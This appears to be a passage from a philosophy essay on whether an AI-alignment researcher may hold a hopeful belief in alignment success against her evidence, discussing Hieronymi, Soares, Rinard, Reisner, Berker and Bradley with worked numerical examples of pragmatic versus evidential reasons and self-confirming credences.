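According to Hieronymi, making oneself believe something differs from an ordinary action in what a person has to answer for. If you are standing in a queue to buy milk, your reasons for buying milk are also your reasons for standing there. But if Ana joins a cheerful team in order to believe SUCCESS, her reason for joining is that the belief would help her work. Once she has the belief, she has to answer for something else, namely whether people will achieve alignment. The number of steps doesn't explain the difference, since preparing dinner also takes many steps and we do it voluntarily. Even a Credamite, who can make himself believe something in one step, as easily as we raise an arm, has to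 answer for whether it is true.

Managing our beliefs is often sensible. Hieronymi describes someone who can't sleep because she is worried about her friends getting home through a storm. She wants to believe they are safe, so she calls them. Her wish to sleep is a reason to investigate, and what she hears on the call is her reason for believing they are home. Ana could likewise investigate alignment more thoroughly in the hope of good news.

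The worrier can expect this to work because her friends are probably home. Ana's prospects are worse, because she can't expect an honest investigation to raise her credence on average. Suppose she is about to read a long technical review, and thinks there is a 25% chance that it will raise her credence in SUCCESS to 0.50. If her present credence is reasonable, the other outcome must be bad enough to balance this. It would have to lower her credence to 0.10, since

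0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.20.

Her reading will therefore most likely make her gloomier, and even the good result falls short of outright belief in SUCCESS. She could improve her chances by reading only optimists, but if she remembers that she chose them for their optimism, their agreement should impress her less.

That leaves manipulation, for example with a pill or years of selective reading. Hieronymi doesn't think this is impossible. It might leave Ana with a belief that she also finds implausible when she thinks more clearly, and people sometimes end up in this unstable state. Or it might hide both the contrary evidence and the belief's origin from her, and then she could keep believing without irrationality as long as she met no reason to doubt it. But Ana works on alignment. She reads about failed experiments and talks to people who expect disaster, so her belief would have to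 survive reasons for doubt almost every day.

### Nate Soares's false beliefs

Soares, who now heads MIRI, once tried something like this and recommended parts of it to others. In *Dark Arts of Rationality* (Soares 2014), he says that certain beliefs he knows to be wrong make him more productive. He keeps them in mental "compartments", which he enters when he has to work especially hard. He never believes them "globally", but he has what he calls local belief, which means acting as if he held them.

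One of these beliefs is that nothing is beyond his grasp. Outside the compartment, he considers it moderately probable that he could eventually understand any idea another human has had. Inside, he is 100% certain, and he finds this helps when he is badly out of his depth. Another is that his willpower does not run out. He thinks it does, but when he feels drained and is tempted to stop work, he tells himself that it doesn't. He says this often works, though he still stops when he is really tired.

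Local beliefs may not be real beliefs. If you asked Soares whether his willpower runs out, he would say yes, so he isn't answerable for the opposite view in the way Hieronymi thinks a believer is. If a local belief were enough to keep Ana working, she could keep her credence of 0.20, and hers wouldn't be the hard case, in which only a real belief in SUCCESS is enough.

Soares also describes a more extreme technique called willful inconsistency. He had convinced his intuitions that people had at most fifteen years before an unfriendly AI arrived, though his considered view was that this was one possibility among many and that the time should be measured in decades. The false belief was always active, so there was no compartment to leave. This technique comes closer to what Ana needs, and its result closely resembles the conflict that Hieronymi says manipulation might produce. But Soares motivated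 himself with alarm, whereas Ana needs hope. So even among people who work on the same problem, the useful false belief may be optimistic for some and pessimistic for others.

Soares didn't recommend that others deliberately hold false beliefs. He told readers who did to check their compartmentalized beliefs regularly against their real ones and to be very careful not to let the false ones leak out. He warned that anyone still working out what they believed could seriously harm themselves, and that willful inconsistency had worse risks, including guilt and intense stress. He also noted that people act on their intuitions by default, even false ones, especially when tired or distracted.

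Soares later added a note disclaiming the whole post. He says that he had lacked the skill to keep what was good in these methods and discard the rest, and that people can get all the same benefits "without once compromising your epistemics". Neither the post nor the note is strong evidence about what works, since both report one man's experience and he measured nothing. But the disclaimer matters to Ana because Soares had once written that he could find no effective alternative to fooling himself, and she has likewise concluded that only a belief in SUCCESS will keep her working.

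### What the belief would cost Ana's plans

Even if Ana can acquire the belief, she still has to decide what to work on, and a false belief could do the most damage there. Suppose she has to choose between two projects. One would extend present alignment techniques to more capable systems. The other would develop tests that show when those techniques have failed, so that a company could stop in time. The first project is worth little if present techniques can't be extended to superhuman systems, whereas the second is worth most in that case.

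On her evidence, Ana thinks there is a 25% chance that present techniques will extend. She puts the chance of SUCCESS at 0.65 if they do and 0.05 if they don't, which gives her usual credence:

0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.20.

Now suppose she gets her credence in SUCCESS up to 0.90 and leaves her views about how the two questions are connected as they were. Those views imply that present techniques have an 81% chance of extending if people succeed and an 11% chance if they fail. Her credence that they will extend therefore rises from 0.25 to

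0.90 × 0.81 + 0.10 × 0.11 = 0.74.

She set out to change one belief for her morale and ended up with a very different opinion about current methods. The table uses made-up project values to show how this affects her choice of project.

| Project | Value if present techniques extend | Value if they don't | Expected value at 0.25 | Expected value at 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend present techniques | 2.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.48 |
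| Test for failures | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.76 |

At 0.25 she would choose the tests, but at 0.74 she chooses to extend present techniques. Her evidence hasn't changed, so that project has an expected value of only 0.50.

The belief may still be worth having if it makes her sufficiently more likely to stay in the field. Suppose her chance of staying is 40% without the belief and 90% with it. Her expected contribution is then 0.40 × 1.25 = 0.50 without the belief and 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 with it. In this case, the belief slightly lowers her expected contribution even though it more than doubles her chance of staying.

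If the two projects were nearly equal in value, choosing the wrong one would make little difference, and the belief would be well worth having. It would also be well worth having if a manager had assigned Ana to the tests, because her expected contribution with the belief would be 0.90 × 1.25, or about 1.13. A cultivated belief is therefore much less dangerous for someone who carries out other people's plans than for someone who decides what a team will do.

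Ana might choose her project at 0.20 and only then start to cultivate her optimism, which would keep the belief out of that choice, much as Soares tried to keep his in compartments. Her optimism could still affect the choices she makes during the project. When an experiment gives an odd result, for example, she has to decide whether to spend a week finding out why. If she is sure that people will succeed, she will be more inclined to put the result down to noise, even though it may be the first sign that a technique is failing.

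Ana would also have to decide how firmly to hold the belief. If she lets it respond to evidence, her reading will gradually take her back towards 0.20 and the benefit will disappear. If she protects it from evidence, the benefit will last, but she won't change her plans when bad news ought to change them. She could ask a colleague who still thinks the chance is 0.20 to decide for her when to change them. But he would now seem far too pessimistic to her, and she would have to keep following his advice when she no longer saw any reason to.

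## The pragmatist case that benefits are reasons for belief

Evidentialists and pragmatists agree that the motivational benefit gives Ana some reason to work on her own mind. Pragmatists think it can also be a reason to believe SUCCESS, and some think a large enough benefit could outweigh her evidence.

Pragmatists usually begin with cases. Rinard describes a patient with a potentially fatal illness, whose chance of recovery is about 20% if she believes she will survive and about 5% if she doesn't. The better chance seems a good reason for her to believe she will survive, even though her survival would still be as improbable as SUCCESS is for Ana. An evidentialist has to say that the patient has no reason to believe she will survive, and at most a reason to get herself to believe it.

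Other cases involve promises and friendship. *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief* (Reisner 2016) adapts Berislav Marušić's example of two social statisticians who are getting married. They know their community's divorce rate and have no grounds for thinking they are exceptional. On many accounts of promising, they can't sincerely promise to stay together for life unless they believe they will, so a reason to make the promise also seems to be a reason to believe they will stay together. Sarah Stroud argues that a good friend discounts evidence of your disloyalty, even without special evidence that you are loyal, because doing so is part of what friendship is.

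These cases alone won't persuade an evidentialist, who can redescribe the benefit in each one as a reason to bring the belief about rather than a reason for the belief itself. Pragmatists therefore have to show what is wrong with that redescription.

### Equal treatment for belief and action

Rinard (2017), in *No Exception for Belief*, defends Equal Treatment, the principle that whatever determines whether other states are rational also determines whether beliefs are. So if it is rational to wear a raincoat exactly when doing so maximizes expected value, the same test applies to believing something. The principle conflicts with the popular view that evidence determines which beliefs are rational, and with the idea that "rational" has a second, distinctively epistemic sense when applied to beliefs.

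In the earlier example, Ana's expected contribution was 0.50 if she didn't believe SUCCESS. If she did, it was 0.45 when she chose her own projects and about 1.13 when a manager assigned her to the tests. If rationality means maximizing expected value and only her contribution is at stake, believing SUCCESS would be irrational while she chooses her own projects and rational once her manager chooses for her, even though her evidence about alignment is the same in both situations.

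Equal Treatment makes it look arbitrary for the evidentialist to redescribe the benefits of a belief as reasons merely to bring it about that you have the belief. Comfort gets you to wear wool socks only indirectly, but nobody concludes that it is merely a reason to bring it about that you wear them. The same comparison suggests a reply to Way, who argued that the benefit must be a reason for action because it gives Ana a reason to join a cheerful group. The comfort of the socks is a reason both to open the drawer and to wear them. If beliefs are like wearing socks in this respect, we should expect the benefits of a belief to give us reasons to take the means to having it.

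Rinard goes further than most pragmatists. On the view she calls Robust Pragmatism, every benefit of a belief is a reason for it, and evidence is a reason only because true beliefs are useful or interesting. If a reliable friend says he will pick you up from the airport in a white Toyota Camry, you have a reason to believe him because you will need to recognise the car. An ornithologist's remark about black swans in Australia may never be useful to you, but it gives you a reason to believe it if you are curious about birds. If you were not curious about birds, and a true belief about the swans could never help anyone, Rinard thinks the remark would give you no reason to believe it. She can still explain why Ana normally attends to the evidence, since anyone planning research needs to be right about what works.

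Singh, in *Evidentialism Doesn't Make an Exception for Belief*, denies that evidentialists give belief special treatment. Fear and intention seem to support him, since a reward doesn't seem to make it rational to fear a harmless spider or to intend to drink Kavka's toxin. Belief would then be one of several attitudes that rewards can't make rational. Since Equal Treatment covers every state, Rinard would presumably have to say that a large enough reward makes it rational to fear the spider. That position is consistent, but someone who starts by comparing belief to fear rather than to raincoats will probably end up an evidentialist instead of a pragmatist about belief.

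Stephanie Leary, in *In Defense of Practical Reasons for Belief* (2017), argues that evidentialists must identify a difference between action and belief that explains why benefits are reasons only for action. One candidate is that beliefs are correct only if they are true, but Leary argues that evidentialists would then have to explain why the standard of correctness should determine what reasons there are. (Yamada raised much the same objection to Shah.) Another candidate is that people can act for practical reasons but can't believe for them, which Leary denies. Her denial is hard to accept in Ana's case, since Ana's credence stays at 0.20 when she reminds herself of the benefit. But this doesn't show that nobody ever believes for practical reasons, and Leary's demand for an explanation doesn't depend on Ana being able to do so.

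### Saving the world without trying

Reisner (2009), in *The possibility of pragmatic reasons for belief and the wrong kind of reasons problem*, separates what a reason is *for* from what *makes* it a reason. A rhino charging at you is a reason to believe that the rhino is angry and also a reason to dive behind your Land Rover. The same fact can support a belief and an action in different ways. So even though the motivational benefit isn't evidence, the evidentialist needs a further argument to show that it must be a reason for something other than a belief.

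Reisner's 2016 paper tries to show that the redescription leaves something out. To apply his argument to Ana, suppose that a demon will destroy the world unless she believes SUCCESS. She already believes it, but she has done nothing to cause the belief and has no desire to have it. The demon will also destroy the world if she does anything to produce the belief.

On the evidentialist's account, Ana believes against her evidence. She didn't cause the belief herself, so she hasn't acted on her reason to cause it. She also had reason to want the belief, but she doesn't want it. Yet she has saved the world. Reisner finds it odd, and "rather high-minded", to say that she is in no respect as she had reason to be. He concludes that the benefit must be a reason for the belief itself.

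An evidentialist can reply that it is wonderful that Ana has the belief, but people don't have reasons for everything wonderful about them. If the demon had instead spared the world because of her blood group, she would not have had a reason to have that blood group. Berker (2018), in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, makes a similar point about other people's beliefs. Your neighbour's believing something may benefit you, but this doesn't give *you* a reason for him to believe it. Reisner could answer that Ana can have reasons for her own beliefs, but not for her blood group. That is true, but the dispute is about whether benefits can be among those reasons, and the demon case doesn't seem to settle it.

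### How large would the benefit have to be?

Even if pragmatists are right that the benefit is a reason for Ana to believe SUCCESS, it might be a weak one. To decide what she ought to believe, all things considered, we would have to weigh every reason for and against believing SUCCESS, disbelieving it and suspending judgement.

Richard Feldman accepts both epistemic and practical reasons for belief but denies that they combine into an overall verdict about what a person ought to believe. In his view, we can ask only what Ana has most epistemic reason to believe and what she has most practical reason to believe. Rinard weighs only practical reasons. Reisner, a pluralist, thinks both kinds jointly determine what a person ought to believe, so he needs a rule for combining them.

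Bradley (2023), in *Can we combine practical and epistemic reason?*, assumes for the sake of argument that there are practical reasons for belief and proposes a rule for combining them with evidence. In his model, a person's evidence first determines which credence would be rational on the evidence alone. A benefit can then move the rational credence away from that point if the benefit exceeds a penalty, which grows with the distance moved and with the weight of the evidence.

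The weight of someone's evidence is roughly how much she has, whichever way it points. Ana has a credence of 0.20 in SUCCESS after studying alignment for years, but a newcomer might have the same credence just because SUCCESS sounds implausible to him. It would take much more new evidence to change Ana's mind than his. In an example that starts from a credence of 0.20 and evidence with a weight of 30, Bradley multiplies the weight by the distance. The table applies this calculation to Ana and to a newcomer whose evidence has a made-up weight of 5.

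| Credence that brings the benefit | Distance from 0.20 | Benefit must exceed, for Ana | Benefit must exceed, for the newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 21 | 3.5 |

If Ana needs a credence of 0.90 to count as believing SUCCESS outright, the benefit has to be worth more than 21 units. If one unit were the value to her field of an extra month of her work, the belief would have to be worth more than 21 such months. But the model doesn't specify how many months a unit is worth. Bradley admits that the numbers are somewhat arbitrary, and replies that this is true of any theory that balances two basic kinds of value. That seems right, but it means we can't say how large the benefit must be until we decide how much it matters to believe what the evidence supports.

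He allows for disagreement about this by multiplying the penalty by another number. Someone who thinks there are no epistemic reasons for belief, as Rinard does, can set it to zero, while an evidentialist can make it infinite. The formula therefore doesn't help us choose between these views.

Pragmatism does give a clear answer in one version of Ana's case, where she chooses her own projects and her contribution is all that matters. The benefit of a belief has to be a *net* benefit, and believing SUCCESS lowers her expected contribution. She therefore has no benefit to weigh against her evidence, and every kind of pragmatist should agree that she ought not to believe SUCCESS.

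### Should small benefits count?

Bradley notes that the penalty could take other forms, and the form makes a difference. We might measure it by how much accuracy Ana should expect to lose. With the Brier score, moving from 0.20 to a credence of *c* raises her expected penalty by (*c* − 0.20)². Suppose we multiply this by 30, and suppose that hope helps her gradually, so that a credence of *c* is worth 3*c* to her. The best credence for her is then the one that maximizes

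3*c* − 30 × (*c* − 0.20)²,

which is 0.25. A smaller benefit would move her less, but any benefit at all would move her a little, because very small departures from the evidence cost almost nothing. On this rule, everyone who would be slightly happier with a better forecast ought to be slightly more hopeful than the evidence warrants.

One way to avoid this result is to ignore small benefits. In 2008, Reisner proposed that evidence alone determines what we ought to believe unless the practical reasons pass a high threshold, in which case they alone determine it. Keeping one researcher at work presumably falls below the threshold, so Ana should stay at 0.20. If her belief were needed to save the world, her evidence would no longer affect what she ought to believe.

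Reisner worried that ordinary weighing would make our beliefs too sensitive to small changes. He imagined a man with excellent evidence that Grodno is in Belarus and a slightly stronger practical reason to believe that it isn't. A little more evidence would reverse what he ought to believe, and a little more benefit would reverse it again. Bradley replies that this happens whenever opposing reasons are evenly matched. If you can hardly decide between giving a dollar to charity and saving it in case you lose your job, a slightly better charity or a slightly worse job market will settle the matter. He adds that Reisner's rule has the same feature, because a tiny change can move a benefit across the threshold.

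Berker raises a more serious problem. Suppose believing SUCCESS would be disastrous for Ana, because she would switch off a safeguard, and her evidence against SUCCESS is now overwhelming. The danger is above the threshold, so on Reisner's rule her evidence doesn't count. But the danger is only a reason not to *believe* SUCCESS, so the rule permits her either to suspend judgement or to disbelieve it. Surely she ought to disbelieve it, since her evidence favours disbelief and she has no practical reason against disbelief.

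Christopher Howard's 2020 version of the rule fixes this. Above the threshold, practical reasons take priority, and evidence then determines which of the attitudes they leave open we ought to have. Ana therefore ought to disbelieve SUCCESS. Bradley objects that it should also matter how far a benefit has to move our credence from the one our evidence supports. If new experiments raised the credence that Ana's evidence supports from 0.20 to 0.50, a smaller benefit ought to justify her in moving to 0.90. On his model, with the weight of her evidence unchanged, the benefit required falls from 21 to 12, while on Howard's rule the threshold stays the same.

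### Can pragmatists be moderate?

Many people want to say that practical considerations sometimes affect what we ought to believe, but that bribes don't. William James is often read as holding a moderate view of this kind. *Belief, Rationality, and Truth* (Ziska 2015) reads him as permitting belief without sufficient evidence when we face two live hypotheses, have inadequate evidence for either, and it matters both which one we believe and whether we believe one at all. Ana probably doesn't meet these conditions, because her evidence makes failure four times as likely as success. Rinard thinks a pragmatist has no good reason to impose these conditions. If a benefit is a reason for belief when the evidence is balanced, it would be ad hoc to deny that it is a reason when the evidence is strong.

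Worsnip's *Can Pragmatists Be Moderate?* (2021) considers a different moderate view, on which how bad a mistake would be can affect what you ought to believe, as in Schroeder's example of the cheque, but a reward for believing can't. Worsnip argues that the most promising explanations of this difference all fail. Moderates may therefore have to accept that rewards count too, or give up the idea that practical considerations matter.

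A moderate pragmatist wouldn't help Ana anyway. She would get the motivational benefit whether or not SUCCESS was true, so a moderate would ignore it, as they would a reward. She might also neglect other precautions, which would be harmful if she were mistaken, so a moderate would count that danger against the belief.

Fogal (2024), in *Reasons and belief*, distinguishes the view that practical considerations are themselves reasons for belief from "pragmatic encroachment", on which they affect what we ought to believe in another way, for example by changing how much evidence we need. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, propose that practical factors shift a kind of threshold for belief without affecting whether the belief is epistemically justified. One of their cases involves a close friend who has set out to get a PhD. An approach like this might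 allow you to believe in your friend on fairly good evidence that a stranger would find insufficient. But it is hard to see how any reasonable threshold could be as low as 0.20.

### Tied evidence and tied prizes

Berker doubts that evidence and benefits can combine in any well-motivated way, because they work differently when evenly balanced. Suppose two equally reliable friends have counted the books in his office, and one tells you the number is odd and the other says it is even. You ought to suspend judgement. Now suppose Berker offers you $1,000 to believe that the number is odd and $1,000 to disbelieve it. Suspending judgement would get you neither prize. So if prizes are reasons for belief, these seem to permit you either to believe that the number is odd or to disbelieve it.

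Reasons for action balance in the same way as the prizes. If you have equally good reasons to walk home by the river and through the city, you may take either route. Evidentialists can therefore explain the prizes simply, as reasons to *bring about* a belief, which is an action. A pragmatist has to explain why two sorts of reason for the same belief balance so differently, and how they can still yield a single verdict.

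The simplest proposal is to add up all the reasons for each attitude and choose the attitude with the most support. But the conflicting reports and the competing prizes would then have the same result if they were equally strong. Another proposal is that benefits should decide what we believe only when the evidence is tied. Berker objects that tied evidence already requires us to suspend judgement, so a benefit that made us believe something would override that requirement instead of breaking a tie. He also imagines that your friends' reports conflict and that someone offers you $1,000 to suspend judgement and a larger sum to believe that the number is odd. He thinks that an extra cent would not justify the belief, that a pragmatist should say an extra million dollars would, and that the amount required should depend on how strong the conflicting reports are.

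He also shows that some rules give strange results as the evidence changes. Suppose believing something would be disastrous for you, and your evidence for it gradually improves from poor to excellent. A revised version of Reisner's rule requires you to disbelieve it at first and to suspend judgement when the evidence is balanced. Once the evidence is excellent, the rule permits you to disbelieve it again, because the evidence supports only belief, which the danger rules out, and the rule doesn't favour suspending judgement over disbelief. It is hard to accept that more evidence for a proposition could make disbelieving it permissible.

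Bradley's model avoids this result. When the evidence strongly supports a claim that would be disastrous to believe, the model favours suspending judgement, because that is closer to what the evidence supports than disbelief is.

It can also explain both kinds of balancing. Suppose the conflicting reports support a credence of 0.50 that the number of books is odd, and have a weight of 30. Moving to 0.90 or 0.10 then carries a penalty of 30 × 0.40 = 12. If you can win a prize worth 15 for either move, you may make either one. If the prizes are worth only 10, you ought to stay at 0.50. Before benefits are considered, the reports together support the single credence of 0.50, rather than supporting 0.90 and 0.10 equally. If one prize is for suspending judgement, the prize for belief must be larger by more than 12, and the required difference grows with the weight of the reports. Berker thought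 a plausible rule should behave this way.

Berker could object that Bradley designed the model to produce these answers. He raises a similar objection to a proposal based on Schroeder's work, on which tied evidence provides a reason to suspend judgement. That reason would always have to outweigh the evidence on each side, however strong it was, and Berker finds it mysterious why it would. Bradley's model doesn't need this extra reason, but unlike the evidentialist's explanation, it needs an exchange rate between evidence and benefits, so the evidentialist still has the simpler view. Whether that is enough to reject pragmatism depends on how convincing we find cases like Rinard's patient.

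Rinard and Feldman don't combine the two kinds of reason, so Berker argues against them separately. Rinard can say that suspending judgement is usually most useful when the evidence is tied. Berker replies that Rinard may face the same strange results as Reisner, depending on how she develops this. She could probably avoid them by saying that disbelieving what the evidence strongly supports is usually more harmful than suspending judgement. Feldman needs to explain why epistemic reasons for a belief balance differently from practical ones. He can't say that epistemic reasons never leave us a free choice, because if two libraries are equally good for learning about a subject, we may go to either.

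Berker's argument also bears on a disagreement among evidentialists about whether the benefit is a reason to *want* a belief or to bring it about. If two equally good friends are standing for the same office, you ought to want each of them to win. Likewise, if prizes were reasons to want beliefs, equal prizes would give you reason to want both beliefs, rather than a choice between them. Because equal prizes do leave you a choice, Berker concludes that they are reasons to bring the beliefs about.

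### A reason to believe something and a reason to think it likely

According to pragmatists, a benefit can be a reason to believe something without being any reason to think it likely. Evidence is a reason to think something likely, and usually a reason to believe it too. Pragmatists don't claim that the motivational benefit makes SUCCESS more likely. Reisner states that a prize for believing something isn't evidence that it is true, and Rinard says the same about the good that believing in recovery would do her patient. The effects of a belief can sometimes be evidence for it, though, as when the belief helps to make itself true.

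Pragmatists need this distinction even to work out how beneficial a belief is. Ana's expected contribution of 0.45 uses the 25% chance that, on her evidence, present techniques will extend to more capable systems. If she instead used the 74% she would accept after acquiring the belief, her expected contribution would be 0.90 × 1.48, or about 1.33, and the belief would appear to justify itself. To judge whether the benefit is large enough, pragmatists have to use probabilities that the benefit hasn't influenced.

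The same is true when Ana makes forecasts for other people. Suppose that believing TRACTABLE keeps her working, and that a funder asks how much it would help to double the size of the field. Her evidence suggests that this would raise the chance of SUCCESS from 0.15 to 0.25, but for the sake of her morale, she has come to think that the chance would rise to 0.40. Even if pragmatism permits her to believe this, she shouldn't give the funder 0.40 as her forecast, because part of that figure reflects what she needs to keep working. He doesn't need to be hopeful to do his job, and he may waste a lot of money if he overestimates what it can achieve. An experiment that supports TRACTABLE would be evidence for both of them, but the belief's benefit to Ana gives him no reason to expect more from his money.

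She can tell him that her evidence supports 0.25 and that she is more hopeful than that. But she would have to remember how much of her confidence came from the evidence, which may be difficult after a few years. The problem would be worse if many researchers let hope raise their confidence. If a hundred of them had evidence that supported 0.20 but reported 0.60 because hope kept them working, anyone who averaged their answers would get 0.60 and might reasonably mistake it for what the evidence supported.

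## When a belief helps to make itself true

The usefulness of a belief can sometimes be evidence that it is true. In a footnote to *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, Hieronymi imagines that you are interviewing people to run your propaganda campaign. You start to think it would be good to believe that one candidate is the best person for the job, and you realise that she has got you to think so. Since the job is to make people want to believe things, the belief's appeal is evidence that it is true. That appeal is therefore a constitutive reason for the belief, one that bears on whether she is the best candidate.

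Your belief doesn't make the candidate any more skilful. She would be just as good at the job if you resisted her, so the attraction of the belief is only a sign of her skill. Ana's belief in SUCCESS, by contrast, would have to help bring SUCCESS about by keeping her working.

### One fact and two reasons

In *Ambidextrous Reasons (or Why Reasons First's Reasons Aren't Facts)*, Nathan Howard collects cases of what he calls ambidextrous facts, each of which gives us both a right-kind and a wrong-kind reason. Suppose Bill will pay you a large sum to believe that he is rich. The offer is an incentive to believe it, and it is also evidence, because people who can afford to give away large sums for no obvious gain are usually rich.

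The two reasons can differ greatly in strength. In another of Howard's examples, a minor demon called Ba'al-zebub threatens to hold up traffic in Manhattan unless you fear him. This shows that he has some power to do harm, which is a right-kind reason to fear him. Now suppose that you will be deported unless you get some documents downtown today. Your incentive to fear him is suddenly very strong, but he is no more frightening than he was before. (He secretly enjoys gardening.)

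Howard thinks these cases show that reasons can't *be* facts. To work out whether you are justified in believing that Bill is rich, we have to count the evidence and ignore the incentive. If each reason were identical to the offer, we would have to both count the offer and ignore it. Howard compares this to inviting all football players and no baseball players to a party, then having to decide whether to invite Bo Jackson, who played both. He concludes that facts *constitute* reasons, so one fact can constitute two reasons.

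One could try to avoid this conclusion by separating the fact that Bill can afford to give away money, which is evidence that he is rich, from the fact that you will be paid for believing it, which is an incentive. We could then treat the offer as merely a wrong-kind reason. Howard replies that this is ad hoc, because someone who concluded from the offer that Bill was rich would be reasoning well. He also sees no guarantee that we can divide every ambidextrous fact this way.

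Whatever reasons are made of, the fact that believing SUCCESS would keep Ana working may give her both an incentive to believe it and some evidence that it is true. The incentive could be very strong, since her whole career may depend on the belief. But the evidence is only as strong as her career's effect on the chance of SUCCESS. If she also needed the job to pay a large mortgage, her incentive would grow without any change in her evidence.

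### How much evidence Ana's belief provides

We can work out the strength of the evidence if we assume that the belief affects SUCCESS only by affecting whether Ana works. Let *b* be the chance that she works if she has the belief, and *n* the chance that she works if she doesn't. Let *s* be the chance of SUCCESS if she works, and *t* the chance if she doesn't. The chance of SUCCESS is then

*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *t* with the belief, and

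*n* × *s* + (1 − *n*) × *t* without it.

Subtracting one from the other gives

(*b* − *n*) × (*s* − *t*).

How much the belief raises the chance of SUCCESS equals how much it raises the chance that Ana works, multiplied by how much her working raises the chance of SUCCESS.

In the earlier example, the belief raised her chance of staying from 40% to 90%, a rise of 0.5. To estimate the other number, suppose that 5,000 people work on alignment and that doubling the field would raise the chance of SUCCESS from 0.15 to 0.25. If the newcomers contribute equally, each of them adds 0.10 ÷ 5,000 = 0.00002. Taking Ana to be a typical researcher, the effect of her belief is

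0.5 × 0.00002 = 0.00001.

If her credence is 0.20 without the belief, then once she knows that she has it, she can raise her credence to 0.20001.

The size of the field is made up, but more generous figures would raise Ana's credence only a little. If she were a thousand times as important as a typical researcher, it could rise from 0.20 to 0.21. If the belief still raised her chance of working by 0.5, her work would have to raise the chance of SUCCESS by 1.4 for her credence to reach 0.90, which is impossible because no probability can rise by more than 1.

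The effect might even be negative. The calculation ignores what Ana does at work, and in the example of the two projects, her belief led her to choose the wrong one, which lowered her expected contribution. If we measure her contribution by how much it adds to the chance of SUCCESS, her believing in SUCCESS is very slight evidence *against* SUCCESS.

A belief can also have a large effect on its own truth and still probably be false. Rinard's patient raises her chance of recovery from 5% to 20% by believing that she will survive. McCormick's *Believing Against the Evidence* discusses a similar case, in which a cancer patient improves his chances by believing, against the odds, that he will live. McCormick thinks we should rarely believe against the evidence, but that it is sometimes permissible. An evidentialist can agree that such a belief is evidence for survival. But Rinard's patient would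 still be believing against her total evidence, which includes the fact that she believes she will survive.

In another case, a trustworthy billionaire promises a woman a million dollars if, and only if, she believes she will become a millionaire. If she believes it, it will almost certainly come true. Her belief gives her nearly all the evidence she could want, whereas the patient's belief gives too little and Ana's gives hardly any.

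### When the whole field shares a credence

One researcher has little effect on SUCCESS, but a whole field may have a lot. Suppose that everyone who might work on alignment has the same credence in SUCCESS, and that the chance of SUCCESS is

0.1 + 0.5 × *w*,

where *w* is the share of these people who actually work. If their credence is at least 0.3, they are hopeful enough for 90% of them to work, so *w* is 0.9. If it is lower, only 20% work, and *w* is 0.2. The table gives the resulting chance of SUCCESS for several credences.

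| Shared credence in SUCCESS | Share who work | Chance of SUCCESS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

Let's say a credence confirms itself if the chance of SUCCESS equals that credence when everyone holds it. Only 0.20 and 0.55 do so here. At 0.20, most people stay away, which keeps the chance low, while at 0.55 nearly everyone works, which raises it. Neither group misreads the evidence, although one is almost three times as confident as the other.

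A credence of 0.90 isn't self-confirming. People with that credence get to work, but so do people with a credence of 0.55, and the extra confidence doesn't raise the chance of SUCCESS. So even in a case designed to favour hope, the researchers aren't entitled to an outright belief that people will achieve alignment.

Ana also could not make the hopeful credence correct by adopting it alone. If everyone else stayed at 0.20 and she moved to 0.55, her own chance of working would rise from 0.2 to 0.9. In a group of 5,000, this would raise *w* by only 0.00014 and the chance of SUCCESS by 0.00007, so her credence would be far too high. If she learned that everyone else was at 0.55, she ought to be at about 0.55 too, but only because she could predict how hard they would work, which she could do even if hope had no effect on her.

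The example also assumes that hope makes people work harder, but confidence can make them work less, as Garriga-Alonso's departure from the field suggests. Suppose that 90% of people work when their credence is below 0.3, because they are alarmed, and only 20% work when it is higher, because they relax. A shared credence of 0.20 would then produce a chance of 0.55, and a shared credence of 0.55 would produce a chance of 0.20. In this version, no shared credence matches the chance it produces. So anyone who recommends optimism on the grounds that it is self-fulfilling first needs to know how researchers respond to it.

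### Why the belief needs independent support

If the 0.5 in the formula were 0, work would make no difference. The chance of SUCCESS would be 0.10 whatever people believed, and only a credence of 0.10 would confirm itself.

A smaller change is enough to remove the hopeful option. If the number multiplying *w* were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the chance of SUCCESS with 90% of people working would be 0.28. A credence of 0.28 is too low to keep them working, and once most of them have stopped, the chance falls to 0.14. In this example, a hopeful credence can be self-confirming only if the number multiplying *w* is at least about 0.22.

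That number measures how much the chance of SUCCESS depends on work, which is what TRACTABLE is about. So in this example a shared belief can appreciably raise the chance of SUCCESS only if TRACTABLE is already true. This is easy to overlook, because two claims about hope sound alike:

- The belief keeps me working.
- The belief improves the outcome.

Ana can find out whether the belief keeps her working by watching herself over several months, without knowing anything about AI. To find out whether it also improves the outcome, she has to know whether her work helps. If a belief appreciably improves the outcome by getting people to work, then more work appreciably raises the chance of SUCCESS, so TRACTABLE is true. She can't know that the belief has this effect unless she has evidence for TRACTABLE, and her morale isn't evidence for it.

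Suppose the researchers are unsure about TRACTABLE. They give a probability of 0.5 to the original formula and 0.5 to the version in which work makes no difference. On average, the number multiplying *w* is now 0.25. If 90% of them work, the chance of SUCCESS they should expect is

0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.325.

So the hopeful credence falls from 0.55 to 0.325. If their confidence in the original formula fell below about 0.44, no hopeful credence would be self-confirming. Someone who argues that we should all believe in SUCCESS because believing will make it likely must therefore first persuade us that alignment work is worthwhile. A pessimist who doubts this can reasonably reject the argument.

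The belief doesn't affect POSSIBLE, because whether some method would work doesn't depend on whether anyone looks for it. The chance of SUCCESS is the chance of POSSIBLE multiplied by the chance that, if there is such a method, people will find and use it in time. If Ana's credence is 0.90 in POSSIBLE and 0.20 in SUCCESS, the second factor is about 0.22. A hopeful field might double that factor and so raise the chance of SUCCESS to 0.40, but the chance of POSSIBLE would still be 0.90, and the chance of SUCCESS could never exceed that however hard people worked.

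### What to believe when two credences confirm themselves

Suppose the researchers know the original formula and how they respond to hope. A credence of 0.20 would fit their evidence if they all came to hold it, and so would a credence of 0.55. Can they choose the more hopeful one?

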